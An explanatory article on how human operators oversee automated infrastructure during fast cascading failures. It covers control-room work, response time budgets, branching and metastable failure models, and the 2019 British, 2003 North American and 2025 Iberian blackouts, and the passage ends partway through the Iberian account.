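# Human Oversight of Automated Infrastructure During Fast Cascading Failures

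## What human oversight of automated infrastructure involves

Human oversight of automated infrastructure means that people, called operators, supervise the machines that continuously run a system and step in when something fails. Power grids, cloud services, air traffic networks, financial markets and robotaxi fleets depend on it. Operators handle a few slow, familiar faults well. They do much worse against cascading failures, in which each failure makes others elsewhere in the system more likely, because the cascade may end before anyone has worked out how it began.

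### Inside a control room

The Electricity National Control Centre, run by the publicly owned National Energy System Operator (NESO), balances supply and demand on Great Britain's grid around the clock. Its staff watch frequency most closely. The large conventional generators on an alternating-current grid spin in step, and when customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down together and the frequency falls. According to NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?*, staff hold frequency near 50 hertz (Hz) by asking generators for more or less output, and they call on reserve when a power station or a cable from abroad suddenly stops supplying power.

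Much of the work is done in advance. NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes forecasters who estimate the day's demand, a strategy team that plans from 24 hours to four hours ahead, and an energy team that dispatches power from four hours ahead to real time. Julian Leslie, who headed the control room when he wrote *Future of GB's Electricity National Control Centre* before 2025, reported that it sent about 200 instructions an hour to between 300 and 400 generators and handled more than a billion data points a day. Software, rather than staff, compares the data with set ranges and raises an alarm when a value falls outside them.

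National Grid's *Our control centre* describes engineers who remotely operate the high-voltage network and locate faults on it. The network includes more than 7,000 km of overhead line and 300 substations.

When an alarm sounds, an operator has to find out what has happened, find the written procedure that fits, and act: order more output from a generator, reroute power around a damaged line, disconnect some customers, or switch an automatic controller to manual. NERC's *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017), a guideline from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, divides the mental work into perceiving the state of the system, comprehending what it means and projecting what comes next. Operators do much of this by telephone. PNNL, a US national laboratory, found in blackout transcripts that operators kept calling neighbouring control rooms for facts that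 displays or other data sources could have supplied. They often called to check what they already believed, which is sensible but takes time.

Automation removes less of this work than one might expect. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed Nordic grid operators and received 15 responses. The operators considered automation essential but said that volatile supply now requires more active balancing, and they worried about reliability, stress and skills. The sample is small, but their worries fit an older argument about cloud computing in O'Reilly's *Ghosts in the machines* that designers who automate whatever they can specify leave people with the rest, including everything the designers failed to anticipate.

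### Three layers, sorted by speed

Operators are the slowest of three layers of control. Automatic protection is equipment or software that disconnects or restricts a component without human approval, and it acts in milliseconds to seconds. Automatic control adjusts output continuously, over seconds to minutes. Operators act over minutes to hours.

NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) divides the timescale more finely. The inertia of spinning machines resists a change in frequency for roughly the first 12 seconds. Governors, which act on a generator much as cruise control acts on a car, act mainly in the first minute. Central regulation covers the span from one to ten minutes, which is when dispatchers first act manually. Rearranging reserves takes from ten minutes to hours. The fast responses only stop frequency from falling further, and the slower ones bring it back to normal.

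All three layers acted on 9 August 2019, when lightning struck a line north of London and about 1.1 million customers lost power. The times below are measured from the electrical fault and come from the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by ESO, NESO's predecessor.

| Time after the fault | Event | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 s | Breakers at both ends of the line open and clear the fault | Automatic protection |
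| about 1 s | A wind farm, a steam turbine and many small generators have cut their output by 1,481 megawatts (MW) in total | Protection and control systems at the generators |
| 10 s | Automatic response has added at least 650 MW | Automatic control |
| 25 s | Frequency stops falling, at 49.1 Hz | Automatic control |
| 58 s | A gas turbine trips, taking away another 210 MW | Automatic protection |
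| 76 s | Frequency reaches 48.8 Hz and relays disconnect 931 MW of demand | Automatic protection |
| 107 s | The control room starts instructing generators to restore frequency | Operators |
| 4 min 42 s | Frequency returns to 50 Hz | Automatic control and operators |
| about 44 min | The last customers have power again | Operators |

The disconnection at 76 seconds was load shedding, which means deliberately dropping some demand so that the rest of the system survives. It began only when the frequency reached the trigger level. According to the log, the control room had 400 MW of reserve units under instruction from 16:53 onward, but the shedding still occurred.

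One human intervention happened at close to machine speed. Staff at the Little Barford power station shut down their second gas turbine by hand about half a minute after the first had tripped, because steam pressure was rising. They had a clear local cue and, presumably, a rehearsed response. The shutdown removed another 187 MW from a grid that had just disconnected a million customers because it was short of power.

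### The time budget

The time budget of a failure is the time between its first detectable sign and the moment after which intervention can no longer stop it. An operator can succeed only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + time for the action to take effect < time budget

In an example with assumed numbers, an overloaded power line heats up and sags, and it will touch the trees beneath it in 20 minutes. An operator notices the alarm after 1 minute, then takes 4 minutes to find the cause, 2 to choose a remedy and 1 to instruct a power station, which takes 5 minutes to change its output. The response takes 13 minutes, leaving 7 to spare. If a neighbouring line also fails and the first line picks up its load, the 20 minutes shrink to 90 seconds. The same operator, with the same skill, would then finish 11.5 minutes too late.

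Neither a faster operator nor a faster remedy would be enough on its own in this case. An operator who noticed, understood and decided instantly would still need 6 minutes for the instruction and the change in output. If the operator took the usual time to decide and then disconnected customers by hand, the total would be 7.5 minutes, even if the disconnection took only half a minute and worked at once. Getting under 90 seconds would require both the faster remedy and an operator who had settled the diagnosis and the decision beforehand.

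Nuclear regulators use the same comparison. In its 2007 guidance on fires at power plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines available time as the time between the cue for an action and the adverse consequences of not taking it. The guidance also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that an action is feasible. To be reliable, the action must be one that different crews can perform dependably under somewhat varying conditions.

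The variation matters because both the time required and the time available are uncertain. PNNL (2024) warns that single estimates of the time required, whether a mean or a 95th percentile, can mask differences among crews and plant conditions. More recent work for the NRC therefore looks at the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. Suppose the time crews need is normally distributed, with a mean of 8 minutes and a standard deviation of 2, and they have exactly 10 minutes. They would be late about one time in six, even though they finish with 2 minutes to spare on average. If the time available also varied, with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes around the same 10-minute average, they would be late about one time in five.

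When people cannot act in the time available, a machine has to do the job. According to GlobalSpec's summary, an American Nuclear Society standard sets requirements for determining whether an operator may perform a safety action or whether automatic protection or a redesign is needed. An old NRC document records that the standard's drafters started from interim criteria on response times and conceded that they lacked adequate data.

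### Four assumptions, and the N-1 rule

Most oversight rests on the assumption that faults come one at a time, are of a known kind, show up on the instruments, and leave time to think.

Grid engineers formalize the assumption of single faults in the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N components to survive the loss of any one of them. NERC's guideline requires coordinators to act so that neither the "most severe single contingency" nor certain specified multiple outages will lead to cascading outages. For power supply, the rule means holding enough fast reserve to replace the largest source that one fault could remove. On 9 August 2019 that source was a 1,000 MW cable link; if the Sizewell B nuclear station had been running, it would have been 1,260 MW. Bialek (2019) notes that the reserve covered only that loss, with no margin for outages the loss might set off.

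Planning for only one loss at a time keeps the problem manageable. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single losses to check but 499,500 pairs, and customers pay for every megawatt of idle reserve. If failures are independent, ignoring the pairs carries little risk. Suppose two large power stations each trip once a year, and operators need an hour to rebuild the reserve after a trip. Both stations would trip within the same hour about once in 4,400 years. Now suppose one trip in a hundred also takes down the other station because of a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause makes several components fail at once. The double loss then happens about once in 50 years, even though neither station has become less reliable on its own.

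Losses in 2019 reached 1,878 MW. ESO treats the failures of the wind farm and the steam turbine as independent and their coincidence as extremely rare. ESO may be right about the internal causes, but both units failed within about a second of the same lightning strike, which is not usual for independent failures. The rule also depends on having enough time between faults to rebuild the reserve. The gas turbine tripped 33 seconds after frequency had stopped falling, when there was no reserve left.

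The other three assumptions fared no better that evening. The wind turbines shut down because of a poorly damped electrical resonance that their controllers handled wrongly. At 49 Hz, protection on various generators and customers' equipment operated in a way that ESO had not previously observed, at a net cost of about 200 MW. These were novel failure modes, ways of failing for which operators have no alarm, model or procedure. (The Iberian blackout of April 2025, which spread through excessive voltage, was also the first of its kind in Europe.)

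NESO acknowledges that operators in the national control room cannot see the small generators embedded in local networks, so they have to forecast the output. Four weeks after the event, the losses from these generators were still an estimate. Local network companies had counted 462 MW, ESO worked with about 500 MW, and its simulation suggested 580 MW. Operators can also get too much information, as in an alarm flood, when more alarms arrive than anyone can read and act on. In this event, they had 76 seconds to think between the lightning strike and load shedding.

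### When the human decision comes

People can make their decision at different points in the sequence, and the choice largely determines how much the time budget hurts them.

With approval in advance, the system or its operators propose an action and wait for permission. In 2019, the local network companies could not reconnect customers until ESO instructed them to, which it did in stages between 16:58 and 17:16. Waiting was safe because frequency was already back at 50 Hz, and reconnecting too quickly might have made it fall again. Where delay is dangerous, this arrangement fails if permission comes too slowly.

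Under supervision with power to intervene, automation acts unless someone stops or corrects it, so its actions go ahead even when the operator is distracted or confused. Most control rooms run this way most of the time. This arrangement is close to the definition of human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when judgment, established criteria or the law indicate that they should. According to the paper, successful oversight requires that the relevant information be available, that the person notice it and interpret it correctly, that they have the authority and skill to act, and that an intervention be feasible at that moment. An operator who has run out of time may meet every condition except having a feasible intervention.

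The remaining option is to set limits beforehand. People choose a threshold and a response in calm conditions, and equipment applies them, as with the 48.8 Hz trigger. This still relies on human judgment, but people exercise it, and make their mistakes, before the failure begins. By Bialek's account, the British scheme exempts critical infrastructure such as hospitals, railways and airports, yet it disconnected Newcastle airport. Its first stage shed only 3.2% of demand instead of the intended 5%, but still stopped the fall in frequency. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may prove infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, and they suggest adding guardrails before deployment. Grid engineers adopted a similar remedy because electrical failures spread too fast for people to intervene.

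### Accidents nobody foresaw

Setting a limit beforehand requires foreseeing the danger. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that this was possible for systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he called a system complex if its parts affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. A system is tightly coupled if one step follows quickly on another, with little slack and few substitutes. In a system with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine into an accident that nobody foresaw, and the tight coupling will spread it before anyone understands it. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because he thought they were common.

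On this view, adding safety devices does not solve the problem, because each device adds parts and connections. In 2019, protective relays disconnected about 350 MW of small generators when frequency fell too fast, which made it fall further. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly simple systems, near dams. A grid with many embedded generators and software-controlled wind farms is probably more complex than that.

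Perrow thought an organisation could not arrange oversight to suit both complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, people on the spot need freedom to improvise, but in a tightly coupled one, staff need to follow central direction and carry out rehearsed responses at once.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin responded to Perrow's dilemma with examples of organisations that seemed to manage it. They studied US air traffic control, the electricity operations of Pacific Gas and Electric, and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, which they called high-reliability organisations. Some had run hazardous technology for decades with very few serious accidents. Their staff train constantly and report small errors, and the organisations keep people and equipment in reserve. They answer the dilemma directly by moving authority, when the pace rises, from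 the formal chain of command to whoever knows the problem best.

Accident counts cannot easily settle the dispute, because Perrow expected these accidents to be rare and a few decades without one are compatible with his theory. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan instead tested both views against near misses in the history of US nuclear weapons, and found more of them than the high-reliability account would predict. The Berkeley cases are still good evidence that practice and organisation make a large difference, at least where crews know their hazards well and meet them daily. Training of that kind helps crews diagnose problems and make decisions faster, which matters a great deal when they have ten minutes to act. But the wind farm in 2019 lost nearly all its output within a third of a second of the fault, too quickly for any crew to respond.

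## How a local fault becomes a cascade

Most faults in a large system stay small. A cascade develops when a failed component's load moves to others that cannot carry it, when one cause disables many components together, or when the response to a fault creates more work than the fault did. The time operators have to respond depends heavily on which of these is happening.

### Load that moves to the survivors

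Suppose five parallel power lines can each carry 100 units and each is carrying 75. If one line fails, its share moves at once to the other four, which then carry 93.75 each. The system survives, as the N-1 rule requires. If a second line fails before anything else changes, the remaining three must carry 125 each. Relays disconnect all three to prevent damage, and customers lose the whole 375 units, although the three working lines could have delivered 300.

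After the first failure, every customer still has power and every line is within its limit, but the system can no longer survive another failure. To restore that ability, operators would have to cut the total flow from 375 to 300, either by starting generators nearer the customers or by disconnecting some customers. They would have to do this before the second failure, and they do not know when that will come.

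Power in a real grid divides among all the available paths, so one failure can overload a line far away. *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such overloads with failures that spread only to their neighbours, as an epidemic or a wildfire does. In the western United States blackout of 2 July 1996, the cascade jumped hundreds of kilometres at several points (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015, *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*).

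Such jumps are common. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) analysed 14 years of records from a North American utility. It grouped outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, because operators usually finish acting within an hour. Within each cascade, it grouped outages no more than a minute apart into one generation, because automatic protection finishes within a minute. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% ended with the first generation. When a cascade continued, the next outage was on the same line in 23% of cases, a neighbouring line in 17% and some other line in 60%. Half of these steps covered more than 100 miles. An operator who watched only the area around the fault would have missed most of these steps.

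### Counting failures by generation

To estimate how large a cascade will grow, engineers can ignore the map and simply count. In the branching model, which other scientists had long used for family trees and epidemics, each failure causes a random number of further failures, λ (lambda) on average. Those failures cause λ² more between them, the next generation λ³, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total from one initial failure is

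1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

The average cascade has 2 failures when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A small rise in λ therefore adds many more failures when λ is already close to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.59 adds less than half a failure to the average cascade, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90.

When λ, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is above 1, each generation of failures is on average larger than the one before, and the cascade can grow exponentially until the system runs out of components. It can also die out early by chance. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when each failure slightly endangers many other components, about 42% of cascades die out on their own even at a λ of 1.5.

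The model leaves out the time between generations, which matters most to operators. If λ is 2, the operator in the earlier example, who needed 13 minutes to respond, would face an average of 3 failures by the time the remedy took effect if generations came ten minutes apart, and 7 if they came five minutes apart. At one minute apart, the average would be 16,383, which in practice means that the system has collapsed. Even an operator who responded in half the time would face an average of 127 failures at that one-minute interval.

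### What the outage records show

*Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) covers nine years of records from a regional grid with about 200 lines. Of the 396 outages in 226 cascades, 100 came after the first generation of a cascade. Each outage therefore led to an average of only about 0.25 more, which is the measured value of λ.

Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, found a similar average of 0.29 among 8,864 outages at a North American utility. But λ rose steeply as cascades continued. It was 0.18 from the first generation to the second, then 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68, and it seemed to level off around 0.75, although few cascades lasted long enough to measure this well. With these values, an initial outage leads to an average of about 0.4 further outages in total, while an outage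 in the fifth generation or later leads to three.

The N-1 rule probably explains much of the rise, because the first loss uses up the margin the rule provides. Dobson and Carreras calculate that reducing λ in the early generations does more to prevent long cascades than reducing it later, so operators have their best chance to intervene early, when the situation looks least alarming.

Cascades are much more likely to last many generations during storms. In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, Dobson (2018) fitted a curve to the number of generations in each of 6,687 cascades. On that curve, 0.5% of all cascades reach at least ten generations, compared with 3.7% of cascades during storms.

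The storm figure also shows a weakness in how researchers measure λ. If the wind brings down two lines half an hour apart, the counting rule puts both in one cascade, even if neither failure contributed to the other. Ren and Dobson state that a "parent" failure need not cause its "children" and that the model only has to reproduce the numbers, which it does fairly well. But λ alone does not separate propagation from the effects of bad weather, and someone who wants to know how much a better relay would help needs that separation.

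The model predicts how many components will fail but not which ones, and it averages over components that differ widely. In a small test grid that Hines and colleagues simulated, one of the nine lines had a λ of 3.78 and the other eight had values below 1. They then removed every possible pair of components, about 4.2 million in all, from a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers. Only 3,170 pairs, or roughly one in 1,300, caused any further outage. Most components had a λ of zero and a few produced far more failures than the rest, so an operator facing a particular fault learns little from the average for the whole grid.

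### One cause, many failures

In a common-mode failure nothing has to spread. The shared cause can be a setting, a software update or a supplier.

Spare copies, the usual defence against failure, do not protect against common-mode failures, in which one fault disables every copy. Suppose a service runs on three identical copies, each of which is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are down together 0.0001% of the time. If they also share a setting that is wrong 0.01% of the time, and the wrong setting disables all three, the service is down for about 100 times as long. A fourth copy would make simultaneous independent failures 100 times rarer, but total downtime would barely change because the wrong setting would still disable every copy.

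Parts of a power grid can fail together because they share equipment or settings. Ren and Dobson noticed that an unusual number of cascades began with six lines failing at once. One reason was that several lines connect to a single conductor in a substation, called a busbar, and relays disconnect all of them when it fails. The relays that disconnected small British generators in 2019 also had similar settings. In cloud computing, the shared component is often a supplier. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted many companies whose own software was working normally.

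*The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu, 2024) cites evidence that nearly all common-mode line failures in western North America start within the same minute. Operators therefore seldom have time to watch such a failure spread and stop it. People can prevent one by testing a setting or introducing it gradually, or they can repair the damage afterwards.

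### Overloads that outlast their cause

A metastable failure is an overload that a feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, keeps going after the triggering event has ended. In cloud services, the sustaining effect is most often the retry, in which a program that gets no answer in time sends its request again.

A brief freeze can overload a service that normally has spare capacity, as an example with assumed numbers shows. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Programs that use it wait one second for an answer and then retry, up to three times. The service freezes for 1.5 seconds. When it resumes, 1,400 requests are in the queue, of which 1,050 are original requests that arrived during the freeze and 350 are retries. A new request would have to wait 1.4 seconds, but the program that sent it stops waiting after one. The service therefore works at full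 speed on requests that programs have already abandoned, while those programs send replacements. Three seconds after the freeze began, each original request is producing four attempts, so the service receives 2,800 requests a second. The queue is now growing by 1,800 requests a second, even though the freeze has ended and customer demand has not increased.

In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, AWS engineer Brooker describes such a service as "Up, but down" because its throughput looks excellent while its useful output is zero. A monitor that measures only how busy the servers are would show nothing wrong.

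The failure continues after the fault that started it has ended, so operators cannot stop it by repairing that fault. As long as each request produces four attempts, the service can catch up only if customer demand falls below 250 requests a second, which means turning away nearly two thirds of customers. Operators could instead stop the retries, bringing the load back to 700 a second, or raise capacity above 2,800. Waiting makes recovery slower. A queue with no size limit will hold about a million requests after ten minutes, and clearing it would take half an hour even if operators then cut demand to 100 a second. Restarting the service to empty the queue is often quicker.

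The service stays down because it uses its capacity on work that is already too late to be useful. Retries alone would not keep it down. If it could reject excess requests instantly and without using any capacity, every request it handled would be useful, and it could handle 1,000 a second when customers originate only 700. The backlog would then clear despite the retries.

A small difference in load can determine whether a system recovers or collapses. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy model of a server that handles three requests per round, with retries starting once more than four requests are waiting. The server clears a burst of eight requests but never clears a burst of ten, even if no new requests follow, because three retries arrive for every three requests served. The paper proves that a metastable state in its model requires a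 feedback loop. A loop alone is not enough, since an ordinary queue also has one and always drains.

### How common metastable failures are

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named the pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* and illustrated it with simplified examples from Facebook. They treat the sustaining effect, rather than the trigger, as the root cause, since many triggers can set off the same loop. They call a system stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload, and vulnerable if it runs well only until something disturbs it.

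Companies choose to run vulnerable systems because they are much cheaper. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. Requests then time out before their answers can refill the cache, so the overload continues. Brooker thinks the paper overstates its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers have long known about this behaviour, but he agrees with what it says about incentives. Adding retries lowers the error rate that a team reviews every week but makes a rare collapse more likely.

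Bronson and colleagues said the pattern was common but did not count cases. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports for it. They looked for a temporary trigger, a mechanism that kept amplifying the work after the trigger had gone, and characteristic remedies such as load shedding. They identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, counting one case from inside Twitter. These included at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade.

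Among the incidents with a reported duration, 35% lasted between four and ten hours, the most common range, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. About 45% of triggers were either engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes, or hidden bugs already in the software. The paper does not separate the two, so engineers' errors at the time account for a smaller share. Load spikes featured in about 35% of incidents. Retries sustained the failure in more than half of incidents, and more than half needed load shedding.

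These figures describe serious outages rather than outages in general, because companies tend to publish reports on serious incidents. Consistent with this, *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as a rare source of failure but a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages. Huang and colleagues also had to use their judgement where a report was vague.

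Huang and colleagues describe the early phase as a race in which engineers try to remove the trigger before the loop can sustain itself. In the retry example, they would have had at most a second and a half to do so. After that, unlike in a spreading blackout, the system is already down and may stay down for hours, so operators have time to think, and a correct diagnosis matters more than a fast reaction.

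Spare capacity is the dependable protection. Huang and colleagues prove that a system will always recover if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest possible amplification. For the service in the example, that is 1,000 divided by 4, or 250 requests a second. One database cluster in their survey was running at 10 to 30% of capacity, and it recovered without further help when its trigger ended. Staying below the limit in the example would leave about three quarters of the service's capacity idle, which few companies would choose to pay for.

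### Protection that works for one component

Retrying a failed request is a sensible precaution for a program, as disconnecting an overloaded line is for a relay. Both can harm the wider system because they respond to local conditions and put more load on other components.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) centre their explanation on feedback between components. Each component reacts to a shock by trying to stabilise itself, but this disturbs another component, whose reaction disturbs the first. They consider overload a symptom, and report a failure at a large gaming company in which the number of active servers instead kept rising and falling. Their view also suggests that, during a retry storm, a server can keep retries in a separate queue and handle original requests first instead of turning customers away. They found that this can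 remove the problem altogether.

For power lines, the evidence mostly suggests that protection systems keep faults from spreading. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu studied line outages that occurred within the same minute, too quickly for operators to act, on grids in the Pacific Northwest and New York. In 93% of cases on each grid, only one line went out. Three or more went out in 2% of cases in the Northwest and 1% in New York, but the largest groups included many more than three. In the Northwest, dispatchers attributed 12% of the outages in these larger groups to schemes that deliberately disconnect equipment to protect the wider grid.

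Protection causes harm when it disconnects many components at once. In the five-line example, all three relays operate correctly and together cause the blackout. In Spain in April 2025, generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, which drove it higher. The protection is still needed, because operators can reconnect an undamaged line in minutes but may need weeks to replace burnt equipment. Engineers can sometimes coordinate the settings so that components do not all disconnect together, but they have to do it before the fault.

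### Why large cascades are less rare than they seem

A bell curve describes quantities that result from many small, independent influences, such as people's heights. Values far from the average are extremely rare. In a cascade, one failure can cause others, so sizes far from the average are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

In a branching model where each failure directly causes an average of 0.9 others (λ = 0.9), with the number following a Poisson distribution, 41% of initial failures cause no others. The total number of failures, including the first, averages 10, with a standard deviation of 30. Yet roughly one initial failure in 500 leads to a total of at least 300. Under a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation, the chance would be below one in a billion billion.

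Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. In a common form, the probability of an event larger than x is about Kx^(−α), where K sets how frequent large events are and α sets how quickly they become rarer with size. If α is 1, an outage ten times as large is ten times as rare. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* gives an α of about 1 for the power lost in North American blackouts.

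*Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) reports power-law exponents between 0.73 and 1.47 for customers' costs at five US utilities. At 0.75, an event ten times as costly is only 5.6 times as rare, so the largest events account for most of the expected cost. Ahmad and Dobson conclude that there is no typical large event and that utilities cannot estimate the average cost of one from any realistic amount of data. Their records include storm damage, however, so the heavy tail does not by itself show cascading. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) likewise reports that large blackouts on the western North American grid carry more risk than medium ones.

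Researchers disagree about what causes the heavy tails. A branching process with λ at exactly 1 produces an α of one half, well below most measured values. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers a simpler explanation, that blackouts vary so much in size because cities do. α was 1.31 for the number of customers affected in US blackouts from 2002 to 2018 and 1.37 for the populations of US cities, a difference within the margin of error. The two explanations are compatible to some extent, since a cascade may determine how many lines fail while the size of the city determines how many customers lose power.

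The mathematical form is less certain than the general pattern. In *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), it fitted only the largest 17% of events or fewer, depending on the measure. Extrapolating it to blackouts larger than any yet seen is partly guesswork, but assuming that the worst has already happened would be less reasonable.

Janicka and colleagues extend the city explanation to traffic and other networks, and conclude that adding capacity can reduce K but generally leaves α unchanged. Stronger lines might halve the number of large blackouts, but with an α of 1.31, a blackout affecting ten times as many people would still be only about 20 times as rare.

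## Power grids: how much time operators had in 2003 and 2025

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 and the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 each left about 50 million people without electricity. In 2003, operators had an hour between the first critical line failure and the start of the uncontrollable cascade, but a software fault hid most of what was happening from them. In 2025, about 80 seconds passed between the start of the final voltage rise and when Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Both grids had already been losing their safety margin before these periods began, but customers had not noticed.

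### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout spread across eight US states and Ontario and cut off 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days. The blackout began on the network of FirstEnergy, which served northern Ohio.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working shortly after 14:14. The operators received no warning of this. They relied on alarms to direct their attention, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. The computer that ran the software failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Technicians had restarted the main computer by 15:08 and found its programs running, but the alarm function was still frozen,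 and they did not ask the operators whether it worked.

Another control room, at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), might have caught the problem. MISO coordinated reliability across the region and used a program that estimates the state of the whole network from incomplete measurements. Earlier that day, an analyst had switched off the program's automatic timer to correct an error and forgotten to switch it back on. The program was not fully working again until 16:04.

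Between 15:05 and 15:41, FirstEnergy lost three 345-kilovolt (kV) lines. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated loads, so none was overloaded, but each sagged into trees that had grown too tall beneath it. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines began to fail. At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, a major path into northern Ohio, because the combination of heavy current and low voltage matched the relay's settings for a short circuit. The cascade was largely over by 16:13 and had shut down more than 500 generating units, most of them within three minutes.

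According to the investigators' modelling, the grid still met the N-1 rule at 15:05, just before the first of the three lines failed. After that, losing one more large component could have overloaded others, and North American policy gave operators 30 minutes to meet the rule again. They could have rearranged generation or reduced demand, but they did not know that the first line was out. The next line failed 26 minutes later.

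Neighbouring companies telephoned FirstEnergy's control room about lines that had tripped, but its operators had no matching alarms and gave the calls too little weight. At about 15:42, one operator told the technicians that the computer system was not updating. The task force concluded that by about 15:46, only disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have averted the blackout. That was about 2.4% of the demand the blackout eventually cut off. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for this, and its operators did not attempt it by hand. They had 20 minutes left, which was probably enough time to disconnect the customers, but very little time to realise that their picture of the grid was wrong and then deliberately cut power around two cities.

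The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force named four groups of causes for the 2003 blackout, three of which concern knowledge. FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its own system, its operators did not know the system's current state, and the regional coordinators gave them too little help with diagnosis. The fourth is that FirstEnergy did not trim trees adequately.

### Voltage and reactive power

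The Iberian blackout was a failure of voltage control. Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Unlike frequency, which is normally almost the same across a connected grid, voltage varies from place to place, so operators have to correct it close to the problem.

On an alternating-current grid, some equipment takes in energy during one part of each cycle and returns it in another. Engineers call this exchange reactive power and measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). It does no useful work overall but strongly affects voltage. By convention, coils, such as those in motors and transformers, absorb reactive power, and capacitors produce it. A local surplus raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. Ohio was short of reactive power in 2003, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) reported, while Spain had too much in 2025.

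A long power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. It produces a nearly constant amount whenever it is live, and it absorbs an amount proportional to the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 60 MVAr and absorbs 80 MVAr at full current, which lowers the voltage slightly. At half the current it absorbs only 20 MVAr, and the surplus of 40 MVAr raises the voltage. Operators who reduce the flow on a line to make the grid safer in one respect can therefore raise the line's voltage.

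Large conventional generators can automatically adjust, within a fraction of a second, how much reactive power they absorb. Grid companies also install shunt reactors, large coils that absorb a roughly fixed amount while connected. Spanish operators connected and disconnected these reactors by hand.

Spanish rules at the time required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Engineers call this a fixed power factor. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give the relation as

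reactive power = output × tan(arccos(power factor))

At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr of reactive power for every megawatt it generates. If clouds or market prices cut its output, it absorbs less, and the voltage rises. Portugal already required such plants to help control voltage. Bialek (2026) notes in *Iberian blackout* that Portugal had no voltage problem of its own and that its grid collapsed because Spain's did.

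### Two oscillations and their remedy

The Spanish grid began 28 April 2025 with few generators that could control voltage quickly. A generating unit in Andalusia that was scheduled to run all day had become unavailable the evening before. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission grid operator, replaced the unit overnight but decided after a morning assessment that the grid didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. Bialek counted ten conventional plants providing fast voltage control, mainly in the centre and north. Much of the solar generation was in the south-west.

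Voltage became more variable from about 09:00. Shortly after 10:30, voltage in part of the 400 kV network briefly approached 435 kV, the upper limit in Spain. Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV.

From 12:03 to 12:08, the grid's power, voltage and frequency swung back and forth about every 1.6 seconds, mainly in Spain and Portugal. The expert panel that investigated for ENTSO-E, the European association of grid companies, traced this oscillation to power electronics in southern Spain. Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at one unnamed solar plant. A second oscillation followed from 12:19 to 12:22, with swings about five seconds long. In this one the Iberian grid moved against eastern Europe, a pattern engineers already knew well.

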